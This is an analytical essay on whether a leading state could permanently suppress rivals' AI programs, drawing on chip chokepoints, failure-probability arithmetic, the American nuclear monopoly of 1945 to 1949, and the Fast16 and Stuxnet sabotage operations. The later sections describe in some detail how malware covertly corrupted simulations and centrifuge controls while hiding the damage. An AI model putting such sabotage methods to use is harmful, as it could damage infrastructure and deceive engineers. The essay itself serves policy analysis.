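# Whether a leading AI power could permanently suppress rival states' AI programs

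## What permanent suppression would require

Suppression means preventing a rival state, against its will, from building artificial intelligence (AI) as capable as the leader's. The leader might be the United States or China, the two states with the strongest AI developers, and either would face the same kind of problem. A leader could refuse to sell the rival advanced chips, corrupt its software, bomb its data centers, or threaten to do any of these. No state has yet tried to suppress another's AI program by every available means, so most of the evidence comes from partial efforts, such as the American controls on chip exports, and from older campaigns against nuclear weapons programs.

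Interest in permanent suppression comes from the claim that a state which loses an AI race can never recover. AI systems can help build better AI systems, so a small lead might grow into a large one and bring military power that no rival could resist. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a cautious version of this claim in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote that if China could not obtain millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least for a while. He thought it unclear whether this would last, but possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) allow that a first mover's advantage might persist for years or indefinitely, but object that a bid for monopoly assumes rivals will accept it. *The three main doctrines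 on the future of AI* (2025) collects similar statements, including one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress became very fast.

To suppress its rivals permanently, the leading state would have to use its lead to stop them from ever building an equally capable system. Building one first is not enough, because a rival could build its own three years later. Those three years may be very bad for the rival, but its loss would not be permanent.

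Governments already act as if AI leads last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "durable lead assumption" and argues that states that drop safety rules to win are relying on it. His main evidence is that the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one, on a public ranking of chatbots, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This is a good reason to doubt that leads last in general, but it is weak evidence about a leader that sets out to cripple its rival, because the United States was then doing nothing harsher than restricting chip sales. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a state that expects a final defeat may go to war to prevent it, whether or not the threat is technically real.

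The prize for winning an AI race is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 for a level of advantages "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". His definition doesn't mention duration, but Patell and Guest adopt one that does, under which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, adds that the concept depends on circumstances, because a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. It also says that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. If the definition includes duration, a leader that cannot suppress rivals' AI has no decisive strategic advantage unless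 its defenses are so good that it no longer matters whether rivals catch up.

Being much stronger than rivals may fall well short of this. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes the claim that some AI could confer such an advantage in theory from the claim that a real state could obtain it in practice. The post cites the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against far weaker opponents. The comparison is imperfect because those wars aimed to remake or prop up governments, and destroying computing sites is a narrower task. But none of those opponents had nuclear weapons. Mateusz is also right that advocates of racing seldom describe what the winner would do after winning.

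### The parts of an AI program

An AI model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers produce it in a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips spend weeks or months adjusting the numbers according to algorithms devised by researchers. The chips and the calculations they perform are both called compute. The chips sit in data centers, which supply them with cooling and a great deal of electricity. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training a leading model and only a few for running a copy of it.

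A suppressor would find some of these parts much easier to take away than others.

| Part | Can an attacker destroy it? | Can outsiders withhold it? | Can the rival copy it? | Can the rival rebuild or relearn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes | Yes, while few firms make them | The designs, but not the chips | Only with its own chip industry |
| Data centers | Yes | In part, through equipment | No | Yes, for billions of dollars |
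| Electric power | Yes | Hardly, in a large state | No | Yes |
| Researchers | Some of them | In part, by hiring them away | No | Yes, by training successors |
| Algorithms | No | Only while secret | Yes | Yes |
| Model weights | Only by reaching every copy | Only while secret | Yes, by theft | Yes, by retraining or imitation |

Compute is the obvious target. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rates the ingredients of AI by how easily outsiders can detect them, count them and deny others access to them, and by how few suppliers provide them. Only compute scores high on all four. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, large for its time, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, which makes it easier to detect. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML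 builds. These suppliers are chokepoints because there are so few of them that a state can cut others off. Both are based in partners of the United States, so if China were the leading power, it would have to create its own chokepoints or rely on other means.

Algorithms are harder to control. The same study rates them low on detection and medium on exclusion. A developer can keep a method secret for a while, but once it is public, anyone who has read it can pass it on with almost no effort. The study gives the example of the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Much of the knowledge is also in researchers' heads. Abiri cites a finding that, as of 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had earned their first degree in China.

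Model weights would be hard to eliminate. They are the most valuable product of an AI program, yet the largest openly published ones are about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Training scatters copies across many machines, and Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. A rival that cannot steal a better model's weights can try distillation, which means training its own model on the better one's answers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic is an interested party, but it concedes that China has world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data. It says Chinese AI companies do not have enough domestic compute, or the revenue and capital to pay for it. If that is right, destroying China's data centers would take away compute that is already scarce and that China would struggle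 to pay for again, but would leave it the researchers, energy and data.

### Slowing a rival, keeping a lead, setting a ceiling

A leading power may want only to slow its rival down, to stay a fixed distance ahead, or to keep the rival below a set level of capability forever. These aims differ greatly in difficulty, but people often conflate them in arguments about AI races.

Slowing a rival's AI program delays its success, and every month of delay counts as a gain. Keeping a fixed lead means renewing that delay continually. Anthropic proposes such a lead, arguing that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and it dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. In its hopeful scenario, China still gets everything American companies release in 2028, but not until 2029 or 2030. A ceiling on the rival's capabilities denies it success altogether for as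 long as the leader keeps up the effort. Permanent suppression is denial with no end date, and only this would make the loss of a race irreversible.

More efficient algorithms need not erode a leading power's advantage, but they make a fixed ceiling on rivals' capabilities harder to enforce. Amodei explains that when companies find a way to train a model with half the compute, they usually use the saved compute to train a smarter one. Both sides can do this, and the side with more chips may gain more. But the compute needed to reach a fixed ceiling keeps falling, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett reports. At the slow rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 400 in five years and two in ten, assuming runs of the same length on the same chips. At the fast rate, it would need fewer than 30 in two years.

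*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that algorithmic progress so far has mostly favored very large training runs, so a state confined to a few hundred chips would probably have gained less than those numbers imply. But it adds that developers facing a long compute shortage might turn to algorithms that make better use of small runs, and a suppressed state would have good reason to try. Such a state could also use methods that need little training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several, including distillation, letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further and typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original.

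Barnett concludes that holding AI below a threshold for more than a few months would require restrictions on research itself. He envisions an international agreement with inspectors and interviews of scientists, but a state suppressing a rival's program without the rival's consent would have neither.

A leader might answer that it can raise the ceiling on rivals' AI over time, since AI that would endanger it today may be harmless to it after ten more years of progress. If so, a large enough lead would protect the leader without a fixed ceiling, but nobody knows how large that lead must be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might well overpower rivals who have only today's systems, yet give no decisive advantage over rivals slightly behind.

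### Four conditions

To suppress a rival's AI program permanently, the leader must be able to detect it, stop it, and stop it again whenever it recovers, and must find the consequences tolerable each time. Even a leader that could destroy every site it found would gain little if one site went undetected.

The leader must know that a rival's program exists and judge how close it is to the forbidden level. Larger programs are easier to detect. Amodei thinks a state can hide a billion dollars' worth of chip purchases but would struggle to hide ten billion. Satellites can spot most large data centers, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that some may be underground or inside other industrial buildings, and that a picture of a data center does not show what its computers are doing. Detection also gets harder as compute requirements fall, because a program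 that needs fewer chips is easier to hide.

Whether the leading power can stop a rival's AI program depends on which parts of the program it can reach. Withholding chips stops working once the rival can make enough of its own, and bombing requires physical targets at known locations.

To suppress a rival's AI program permanently, the leading power would have to act repeatedly, a condition that arguments about AI races most often skip. A program that has lost its data centers still has its researchers and their methods, and probably copies of its model weights. It therefore starts rebuilding from well ahead of where it first started, and the people running it now know what the leading power looks for.

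A state attempting permanent suppression would have to account for the rival's retaliation. Patell and Guest observe that a decisive advantage requires bringing the expected harm from retaliation below unacceptably disastrous levels. That is a severe requirement against a state with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. The rival can also attack the leader's own AI program, a danger that Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Successive governments would have to accept these risks. Patell and Guest stress that a state's aims shift as its officials change, which they treat as a reason for rivals to distrust promises of restraint. The same turnover is a reason to doubt that a leader would sustain suppression, since an American campaign of fifty years would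 run through at least twelve presidential terms.

### The arithmetic of permanence

Even a small yearly risk of failure adds up over a long period. Suppose suppression fails in any one year with probability p, where failure means a rival reaches the forbidden level before the leader notices or can act. If p stays constant and each year is independent of the last, the chance that suppression lasts n years is (1 − p)^n. The values below are illustrative because nobody has measured p.

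If suppression has a 5% chance of failing each year, it has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of lasting ten years and about an 8% chance of lasting fifty. It is more likely than not to fail within fourteen years. For a 90% chance of lasting fifty years, the leader would have to reduce the yearly chance of failure to about 0.2% (1 − 0.9^(1/50)), or roughly one failure every 475 years. These figures assume a single rival. If three states each have an independent 5% chance of breaking out every year, the leader has only a 21% chance of suppressing all of them for ten years.

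The formula assumes that a single failure permanently ends suppression. This may be nearly true for AI, because after one failure the rival would have model weights that it could copy and hide. For this reason, Barnett classes developing a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

The assumption of a constant yearly chance of failure is weaker. If the chance varies, the probability that suppression survives is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) and so on, where p is each year's chance of failure, and whether p rises or falls matters more than where it starts. A growing lead could lower p if the leader's AI steadily improved its surveillance and weapons. If p starts at 5% and halves every year, the yearly chances sum to only 10%, and suppression has about a 90% chance of lasting forever. The decline has to be fast, though. If p is 5% in the first year, half of that in the second,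 a third of it in the third and so on, suppression has about an 80% chance of reaching its fiftieth year but is still certain to fail eventually, because the yearly chances add up without limit. Cheaper training and a rival's growing chip industry raise p. If p starts at just 1% and rises by one percentage point a year, suppression has a 57% chance of lasting ten years and a 10% chance of lasting twenty.

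## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only state with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. This monopoly is the closest historical precedent for an AI leader that wants to stop a rival from catching up. The American government tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union and proposed a treaty banning national bomb programs. It never attacked the Soviet program, although some American officers and officials wanted it to.

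Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime research, thought the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. They wanted an international agreement to prevent secret research. Their estimate was closer to the truth than the date American intelligence later settled on.

### Buying up the uranium

Every atomic bomb of the time needed uranium, either as the explosive or as the raw material for plutonium. In June 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy as much of the world's uranium ore as they could. Its chairman was General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first bombs. By 1947 Groves had paid $37.5 million into the Trust's account, about $686 million in 2025 money, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project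 feed materials program*. In 1944 the Trust bought about 1,560 tonnes of ore from the Belgian Congo.

By the end of 1945 the Trust seemed close to its goal, but Groves (1945) wrote in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* that complete control of the world's uranium was impossible. He reported that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of output from the countries then producing uranium, but only 35% of the large low-grade deposits that a state might develop over ten years or more if it ignored cost. The Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest of those deposits. Groves called Soviet resources "far inferior" and thought them probably unusable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

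Stalin's government did disregard the costs of mining uranium. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) describes how the secret police took over the mines and used prisoners to work them. Even so, in spring 1945 they could count only 430 tons of available ore. The shortage delayed the bomb project after the war until the Soviet Union began to mine deposits in Czechoslovakia and in its occupation zone in Germany. A State Department memorandum records that by July 1949 American intelligence estimated Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, about four fifths of it from outside Soviet borders. The accumulated stock was probably about 1,325 tons. Groves had considered 100 tons of uranium and thorium the practical minimum for an atomic project.

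The Trust could outbid anyone for Congolese ore, but it could not bid for mines in Soviet-occupied territory. Nobody has measured how much it delayed the Soviet project. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reports that lack of progress seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority in the summer of 1947, so the project was evidently in some trouble. Part of that trouble would have existed without the Trust, because Soviet ore was poor and geologists had found little of it before the war.

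### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

American analysts could observe almost none of the Soviet program directly. The interior ministry controlled its sites, which were deep inside the country, and by March 1948 no useful scientific information was coming out. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) recounts how the analysts' forecasts of the program changed.

| Date of forecast | When analysts expected the first Soviet bomb |
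|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The analysts issued their last forecast five days before the Soviet test. Their estimate of the most probable date had become less accurate as they did more work, mainly because they based it on uranium supply. They estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys, assumed that the Trust and the export controls on equipment were working, and then applied the timetable of the American project.

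They had evidence that should have changed their minds. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that it was making 500 kilograms of very pure calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. Such calcium could be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and analysts could think of no non-nuclear use for so much of it. Bitterfeld was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States produced three to five tons a year. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of the calcium going to a uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow. The quantities implied that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

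The analysts decided that this was impossible because the Soviet Union did not have enough ore. In their June 1947 report, they even took the mismatch as a sign that the program was going badly, and credited it with at most a small pilot reactor. Steury writes that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals, but Western intelligence had no direct evidence of them. The effort to deny the Soviets uranium therefore did harm as well as good, because the analysts' faith in it led them to dismiss a well-placed source who was telling them it had failed.

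The United States did much better at detecting the test itself. The Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and government scientists had built a system to pick up traces of nuclear explosions, and *JOE-1* (2009) suggests that President Truman's announcement of the test probably stunned Stalin, who did not know the system existed. But eight weeks later the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) still placed the explosion "somewhere in Siberia", although the test site was in Kazakhstan. A system that detects explosions also gives no warning until a rival already has a bomb, which is too late to prevent it.

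### What the spies contributed

Soviet agents, including Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass, penetrated the Manhattan Project during the war. Mellor writes that intelligence from the West and warnings from a Soviet physicist helped persuade Stalin to start a serious bomb project in the autumn of 1942. Espionage later supplied much of the bomb's design. Lobner says the device used in the first Soviet test may have been very similar to Fat Man, the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

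But even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union needed uranium and had to build the reactors and chemical plants that turn it into plutonium. Steury lists other things that helped: the information the Americans published after the war, the German scientists who went to work in the Soviet Union, and the certainty that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had lacked when they began. According to a RAND study reported in TIME's *Russian Manhattan Project*, Soviet physicists were not far behind by 1945, and the surprise was that they took so long.

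American analysts did not know how much Soviet spies had stolen. They considered that espionage and German expertise might have helped the Soviet program, but judged that its shortage of good ore cancelled out the benefit. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Groves told a magazine in 1948 that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, skills and scientists to come close to duplicating the Manhattan Project.

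### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to end the Soviet program by agreement. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946) to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mining onward, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. States could run harmless projects under license. Inspectors would have free access, and their job would be simplified because any dangerous plant that a state ran itself would be a violation, regardless of its stated purpose.

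Baruch thought punishment was the central issue. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers could veto penalties. Baruch wanted penalties for atomic violations fixed in advance and exempt from the veto. He warned that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, leaving no time for long debate.

The Baruch Plan sought to suppress rival programs by consent. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its project and open its territory while the United States still had bombs, because the Americans promised to stop production and dispose of their stock only once the whole system was working. Even then, the United States would have kept the scientists who knew how to build more. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons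 and destroy existing stocks. Under that agreement, the Americans would have had to give up their bombs without the controls that Baruch thought essential.

The Commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that Gromyko again objected to losing the veto and was likely to oppose the plan in the Security Council, where he could still veto it. The plan never came into force.

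Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. By 1950 the American government had doubts too. Giving up atomic weapons would have weakened the United States more than the Soviet Union, whose strength in Europe was its army.

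### The case for striking first

With no treaty in sight, some Americans argued for preventive war. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, finds the idea in official papers well before the Soviet test. A board led by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini, and in December 1947 it recommended that the United States be ready to attack before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the board's report to Truman with the paragraphs on striking first marked, and told him that the choice was political and therefore his. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, an adviser to the board, argued in a classified 1948 memorandum for a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons.

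The best-known advocates of preventive war spoke up in 1950, a year after the monopoly had ended. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in August that the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview and lost his post for it. The bad forecasts may have contributed to the delay, since an official who expected no Soviet bomb until 1953 had little reason to press for war in 1948.

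Scholars disagree about how widespread such views were. The strategist Bernard Brodie later remembered preventive war as a live issue among a very small minority. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks it was more than that. The title of his article "A Wasting Asset", on American strategy from 1949 to 1954, refers to an advantage that loses value the longer its owner waits to use it. *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) reviews a later book in which he argues that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had realized. Betts praises Trachtenberg for admitting that his research had changed his mind on this, but finds him better at explaining why preventive war was tempting than why it was a bad idea.

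A large atomic offensive would probably not have defeated the Soviet Union. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (May 1949), Harmon, Rice and colleagues assessed a plan to attack seventy Soviet target areas in about thirty days. They generously assumed that every bomb would reach its target. They predicted that Soviet industry would temporarily lose 30 to 40% of its capacity and that up to 2.7 million people would die. The Soviet government would not surrender, most of its people would become more willing to fight, and its armies could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Shortages, especially of fuel, would weaken those armies only later. Harmon and colleagues still wanted the bombs used early if war came, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast.

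The stockpile was small for such a plan. The United States built 120 bombs of the Fat Man type between 1947 and 1949, according to Wikipedia's *Joe 1*, so even one bomb for each target area would have used more than half of them. The country had nearly 300 bombs by mid-1950, after the monopoly had ended.

Harmon's committee was asking how to win a general war. Its target lists cover industries such as oil, steel, aircraft and electric power, but not the Soviet bomb project. A strike on the project alone might have killed far fewer people, but planners would have needed to know where its reactors were, and in 1947 the analysts doubted it had any large ones. The Soviet Union could also have rebuilt the project, because its scientists already knew how, and the United States would have had to watch for a second program and perhaps attack again.

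*NSC-68* (1950), the National Security Council paper that set American strategy after the Soviet test, favored "means short of war" for both practical and ideological reasons. The Council considered isolation, continuing existing policy, war and a rapid military build-up, and preferred the build-up. It believed that in a war starting in 1950 the United States could strike a powerful atomic blow, but that Western armies could otherwise only fight delaying actions while they mobilized. It also ruled out using the threat of atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into acceptable agreements. Truman later wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace". Gentile cautions that Truman was projecting a later policy of deterrence onto years when planners thought mainly about winning.

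### Which reasons carry over to AI

The monopoly should have been easier to hold than most. The Soviet program started with very little uranium, and until 1949 the Soviet Union could not retaliate against an atomic attack with atomic weapons of its own. But its army could overrun much of Western Europe, which made war look very costly. An AI leader would face a stronger deterrent, because the United States and China both have second-strike capability. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

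The shortage of bombs has no real equivalent today, because a leading AI power would target data centers and could use conventional missiles or malicious software. Domestic opinion would probably restrain it less, too. Atomic war meant killing millions of people in cities, while sabotage that kills nobody or can't be traced would be much easier for a government to defend or conceal.

American intelligence is far better than it was in 1949, when it had no satellites, but better surveillance would not necessarily prevent the worst mistake of the 1940s, which was an error of reasoning. An analyst who trusts the American chip controls on China, in force since 2022, could estimate Chinese computing capacity from known sales and explain away signs of a larger program, much as the CIA explained away the calcium. Groves's figures also suggest that a chokepoint that looks almost complete at market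 prices may be much weaker against a state that will pay any price.

Theft would do more damage to an AI monopoly than it did to the nuclear one. The Soviet Union needed years of mining and construction before it could use what its spies had stolen, but a state that stole the weights of a leading AI model could run the model as soon as it had a modest number of suitable chips.

A Baruch Plan for AI would also be harder to police. Baruch could treat any dangerous type of nuclear plant under national control as a violation because such plants had few innocent uses. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need extensive access to a state's economic and military secrets to tell them apart.

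Atomic bombs did not help their owner build better bombs, but AI may help build better AI. If it does, the leader's advantage could grow while it waits, whereas in 1950 the National Security Council believed that American strength was declining relative to the Soviet Union's. The leader would then have less reason to attack early than the Americans had in 1948, but its rival would have more, because the rival's chance of stopping the leader would be shrinking.

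## Cyber sabotage of research: fast16, Stuxnet and AI training runs

In 1948 a government that wanted to stop a rival's weapons program by force had to bomb it, but by 2005 it could also corrupt the program's computers. Researchers have since reconstructed two such operations in detail. Fast16 falsified simulations of nuclear explosions, and Stuxnet broke uranium centrifuges in Iran. In both, the attackers hid the sabotage so that engineers would blame their own work. This might appeal to a leading AI power, because a rival that doesn't recognize sabotage has no reason to retaliate.

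### Fast16

SentinelOne's *fast16* (April 2026) gave the first public account of the malware. The security company dates the malware's components to the summer of 2005. The most important one was a driver, a low-level program that loads when Windows starts. Whenever the computer opened another program, the driver compared that program's code with 101 stored patterns and altered any matching code in memory so that the program gave wrong results.

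Fast16 also used weak administrator passwords to copy itself to other machines on the same network, but it avoided any machine that had one of 18 security products. An engineer can normally expose a faulty calculation by repeating it on another computer, but a second computer on an infected network would probably have given the same wrong answer.

SentinelOne compared the patterns with software of the period and found three candidate targets: LS-DYNA (crash and explosion simulation), PKPM (structural engineering) and MOHID (water modeling). Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), a separate analysis published that month, also favored LS-DYNA but could not identify the physical process. It highlighted a reference value of 19.0 in the malware's settings. The unit is unknown, but uranium metal has a density of about 19 grams per cubic centimeter.

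*Fast16*, a paper by Symantec, the security firm that had earlier deciphered Stuxnet, confirmed that LS-DYNA was a target and identified a similar program, AUTODYN, as another. The malware tampered only with simulations of high explosives, and only when the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium reaches that density only inside an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a uranium core until a chain reaction starts. The malware then reduced the pressure that the program reported. In one version, the reduction grew steadily until, at a density of 60, the reported pressure was 1% of the true figure. At a density of 33, the reported pressure would have been about a tenth too low.

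It is less clear what the engineers were meant to believe. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Symantec's researchers and David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, think the false data made working designs look like failures, so that the team would waste time fixing a nonexistent problem. But in Symantec's test, the altered program overstated how far the material was compressed, which could make a poor design look good. Symantec leaves both possibilities open and adds that an expert might have noticed the inconsistencies.

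Some engineers may have noticed that their results were wrong. Fast16 contains separate patches for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added one for an older version after writing one for a newer version. Symantec suggests that the users went back to the older version when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then added a patch for it. If so, the attackers had ongoing intelligence about which software the team was using.

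There is strong evidence that a state built Fast16, but only circumstantial evidence about which one. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked tools stolen from the American National Security Agency (NSA). One tool listed drivers that NSA operators might find on a target's computer, with advice on how to respond. The advice for Fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". Zero Day concludes that the United States, Israel or another ally probably made it, and Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says it is probably American. Iran is the most likely target, because of the malware's timing and focus on uranium, and because academic publications show that Iranians used both programs. Albright says he cannot rule out North Korea or possibly Syria.

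Fast16 stayed out of public view for more than twenty years. In October 2017, somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. A SentinelOne researcher found it there in 2019, but he and a colleague could not work out its purpose until they used AI to analyze it. Fast16 was usable for a much shorter time than it was secret, because its driver does not run on Windows 7, released in 2009, or later versions.

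Nobody has measured how much delay Fast16 caused. A 2007 US intelligence assessment concluded that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. Albright believes the work continued on a much smaller scale, mainly as computer simulation, which would have made the simulations unusually important. If he is wrong, Fast16 may have run for years while disrupting very little.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

The United States and Israel developed Stuxnet to slow uranium enrichment at Iran's Natanz plant, where centrifuges spun uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts that President George W. Bush disliked his two options, backing an Israeli air strike or continuing to negotiate, and asked for a third. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, and according to Zero Day, a Dutch agent secretly installed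 the malware in autumn 2007.

Stuxnet took over the controllers that set the centrifuges' speed. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes one sequence of attacks on the plant's IR-1 centrifuges, which had a nominal frequency of 1,064 rotations per second. For fifteen minutes, Stuxnet commanded speeds of up to 1,410, close to the speed at which the aluminum rotor flies apart. About 27 days later, it commanded the centrifuges to slow almost to a stop for fifty minutes, then returned them to normal. After another 27 days, the sequence started again. Meanwhile, the operators saw recordings of normal readings, and the plant's managers blamed human error.

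Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Natanz regularly, so outsiders could follow some of the damage. The worst was in module A26, a section of the plant with 18 groups, or cascades, of 164 centrifuges each.

| IAEA reporting date | State of the 18 cascades in module A26 |
|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 enriching, 6 spinning without uranium |
| August 2009 | 10 enriching, 8 spinning without uranium |
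| November 2009 | 6 enriching, 12 spinning without uranium |
| February 2010 | 6 enriching, at least 11 disconnected |
| August 2010 | 6 still out of operation |

Albright and colleagues infer that about 1,000 centrifuges broke and that Iran replaced them in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak in November 2009. But the IR-1 centrifuge was fragile, and officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10% could fail in an ordinary year, or about 870 at that peak. The plant therefore lost roughly as many centrifuges in a few months as it could have lost in a year without sabotage.

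Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and then held steady for months, though far below what its centrifuges should have produced. Iran was also using more uranium gas per kilogram of output, which may mean that the remaining centrifuges were working badly. The stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*.

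Observers drew very different conclusions from these numbers. That December, the US Department of Defense (2010) circulated a news digest with a headline saying Stuxnet had set the Iranian program back two years. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of its impact circumstantial and inconclusive. She found the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed, and thinks Iran may even have gained from it. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), she argues that the attack exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and that Iran had more centrifuges afterwards than before.

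The political scientist Jon Lindsay credits Stuxnet with a little more effect, concluding that at best it produced "only a temporary slow-down" in the rate of enrichment, as quoted by the Cato Institute. In a 2013 article, Lindsay also argues that the operation undermined the popular idea that cyber weapons favor the weak. Stuxnet was so complicated to build that it mainly suited a powerful state, and it added only marginally to that state's power.

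Rising output does not prove that Stuxnet failed, because Iran might have produced still more without it. Barzashka's conclusion also covers only the 2009 version, not whatever an earlier version did after 2007. *To kill a centrifuge*, by the industrial control systems specialist Langner, adds that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the trouble in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. But the lost centrifuges could have caused a two-year delay only by holding up the whole program, and Iran had thousands of others, many installed but not yet enriching. The figures fit a disruption of some months in one part of the plant much better.

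### Why cyber weapons wear out

A successful malware attack is harder to repeat than a missile strike, because malware depends on flaws in particular software that the defender does not know about.

Stuxnet stayed hidden for about three years. It then spread to computers outside Natanz and made some of them crash, and in July 2010 an analyst at the antivirus company VirusBlokAda announced the discovery. Security firms analyzed the code and published their findings. By January 2011, patches existed for every known vulnerability that Stuxnet had exploited, according to ESET's *Stuxnet Information and Resources* (2011). Iran had briefly stopped enrichment in November 2010, possibly to clean its systems, and its president said that Iranian experts had taken steps to prevent another such attack.

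A target that discovers an attack learns more than which flaws to patch. From Stuxnet, the Iranians learned that attackers could reach a plant with no internet connection, that these attackers knew details of its equipment that even the IAEA did not, and that the readings in the control room could not be trusted. A team that has learned this will check its instruments independently, whatever malware comes next. Other states can also read the published analyses, and Albright and colleagues worried that someone might turn a modified Stuxnet on American power grids. Aanonsen describes scholars' claims that Iran made offensive cyber operations a priority after Stuxnet, and reports that Iran soon deployed malware that wiped its victims' data.

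The attackers did get one benefit from being found out. Zero Day reports that Iranian engineers afterwards suspected sabotage whenever something went wrong. Such suspicion wastes the target's time with no further effort from the attacker. But it also leads the target to adopt checks that make the next attack harder, so the benefit probably shrinks as those checks become routine.

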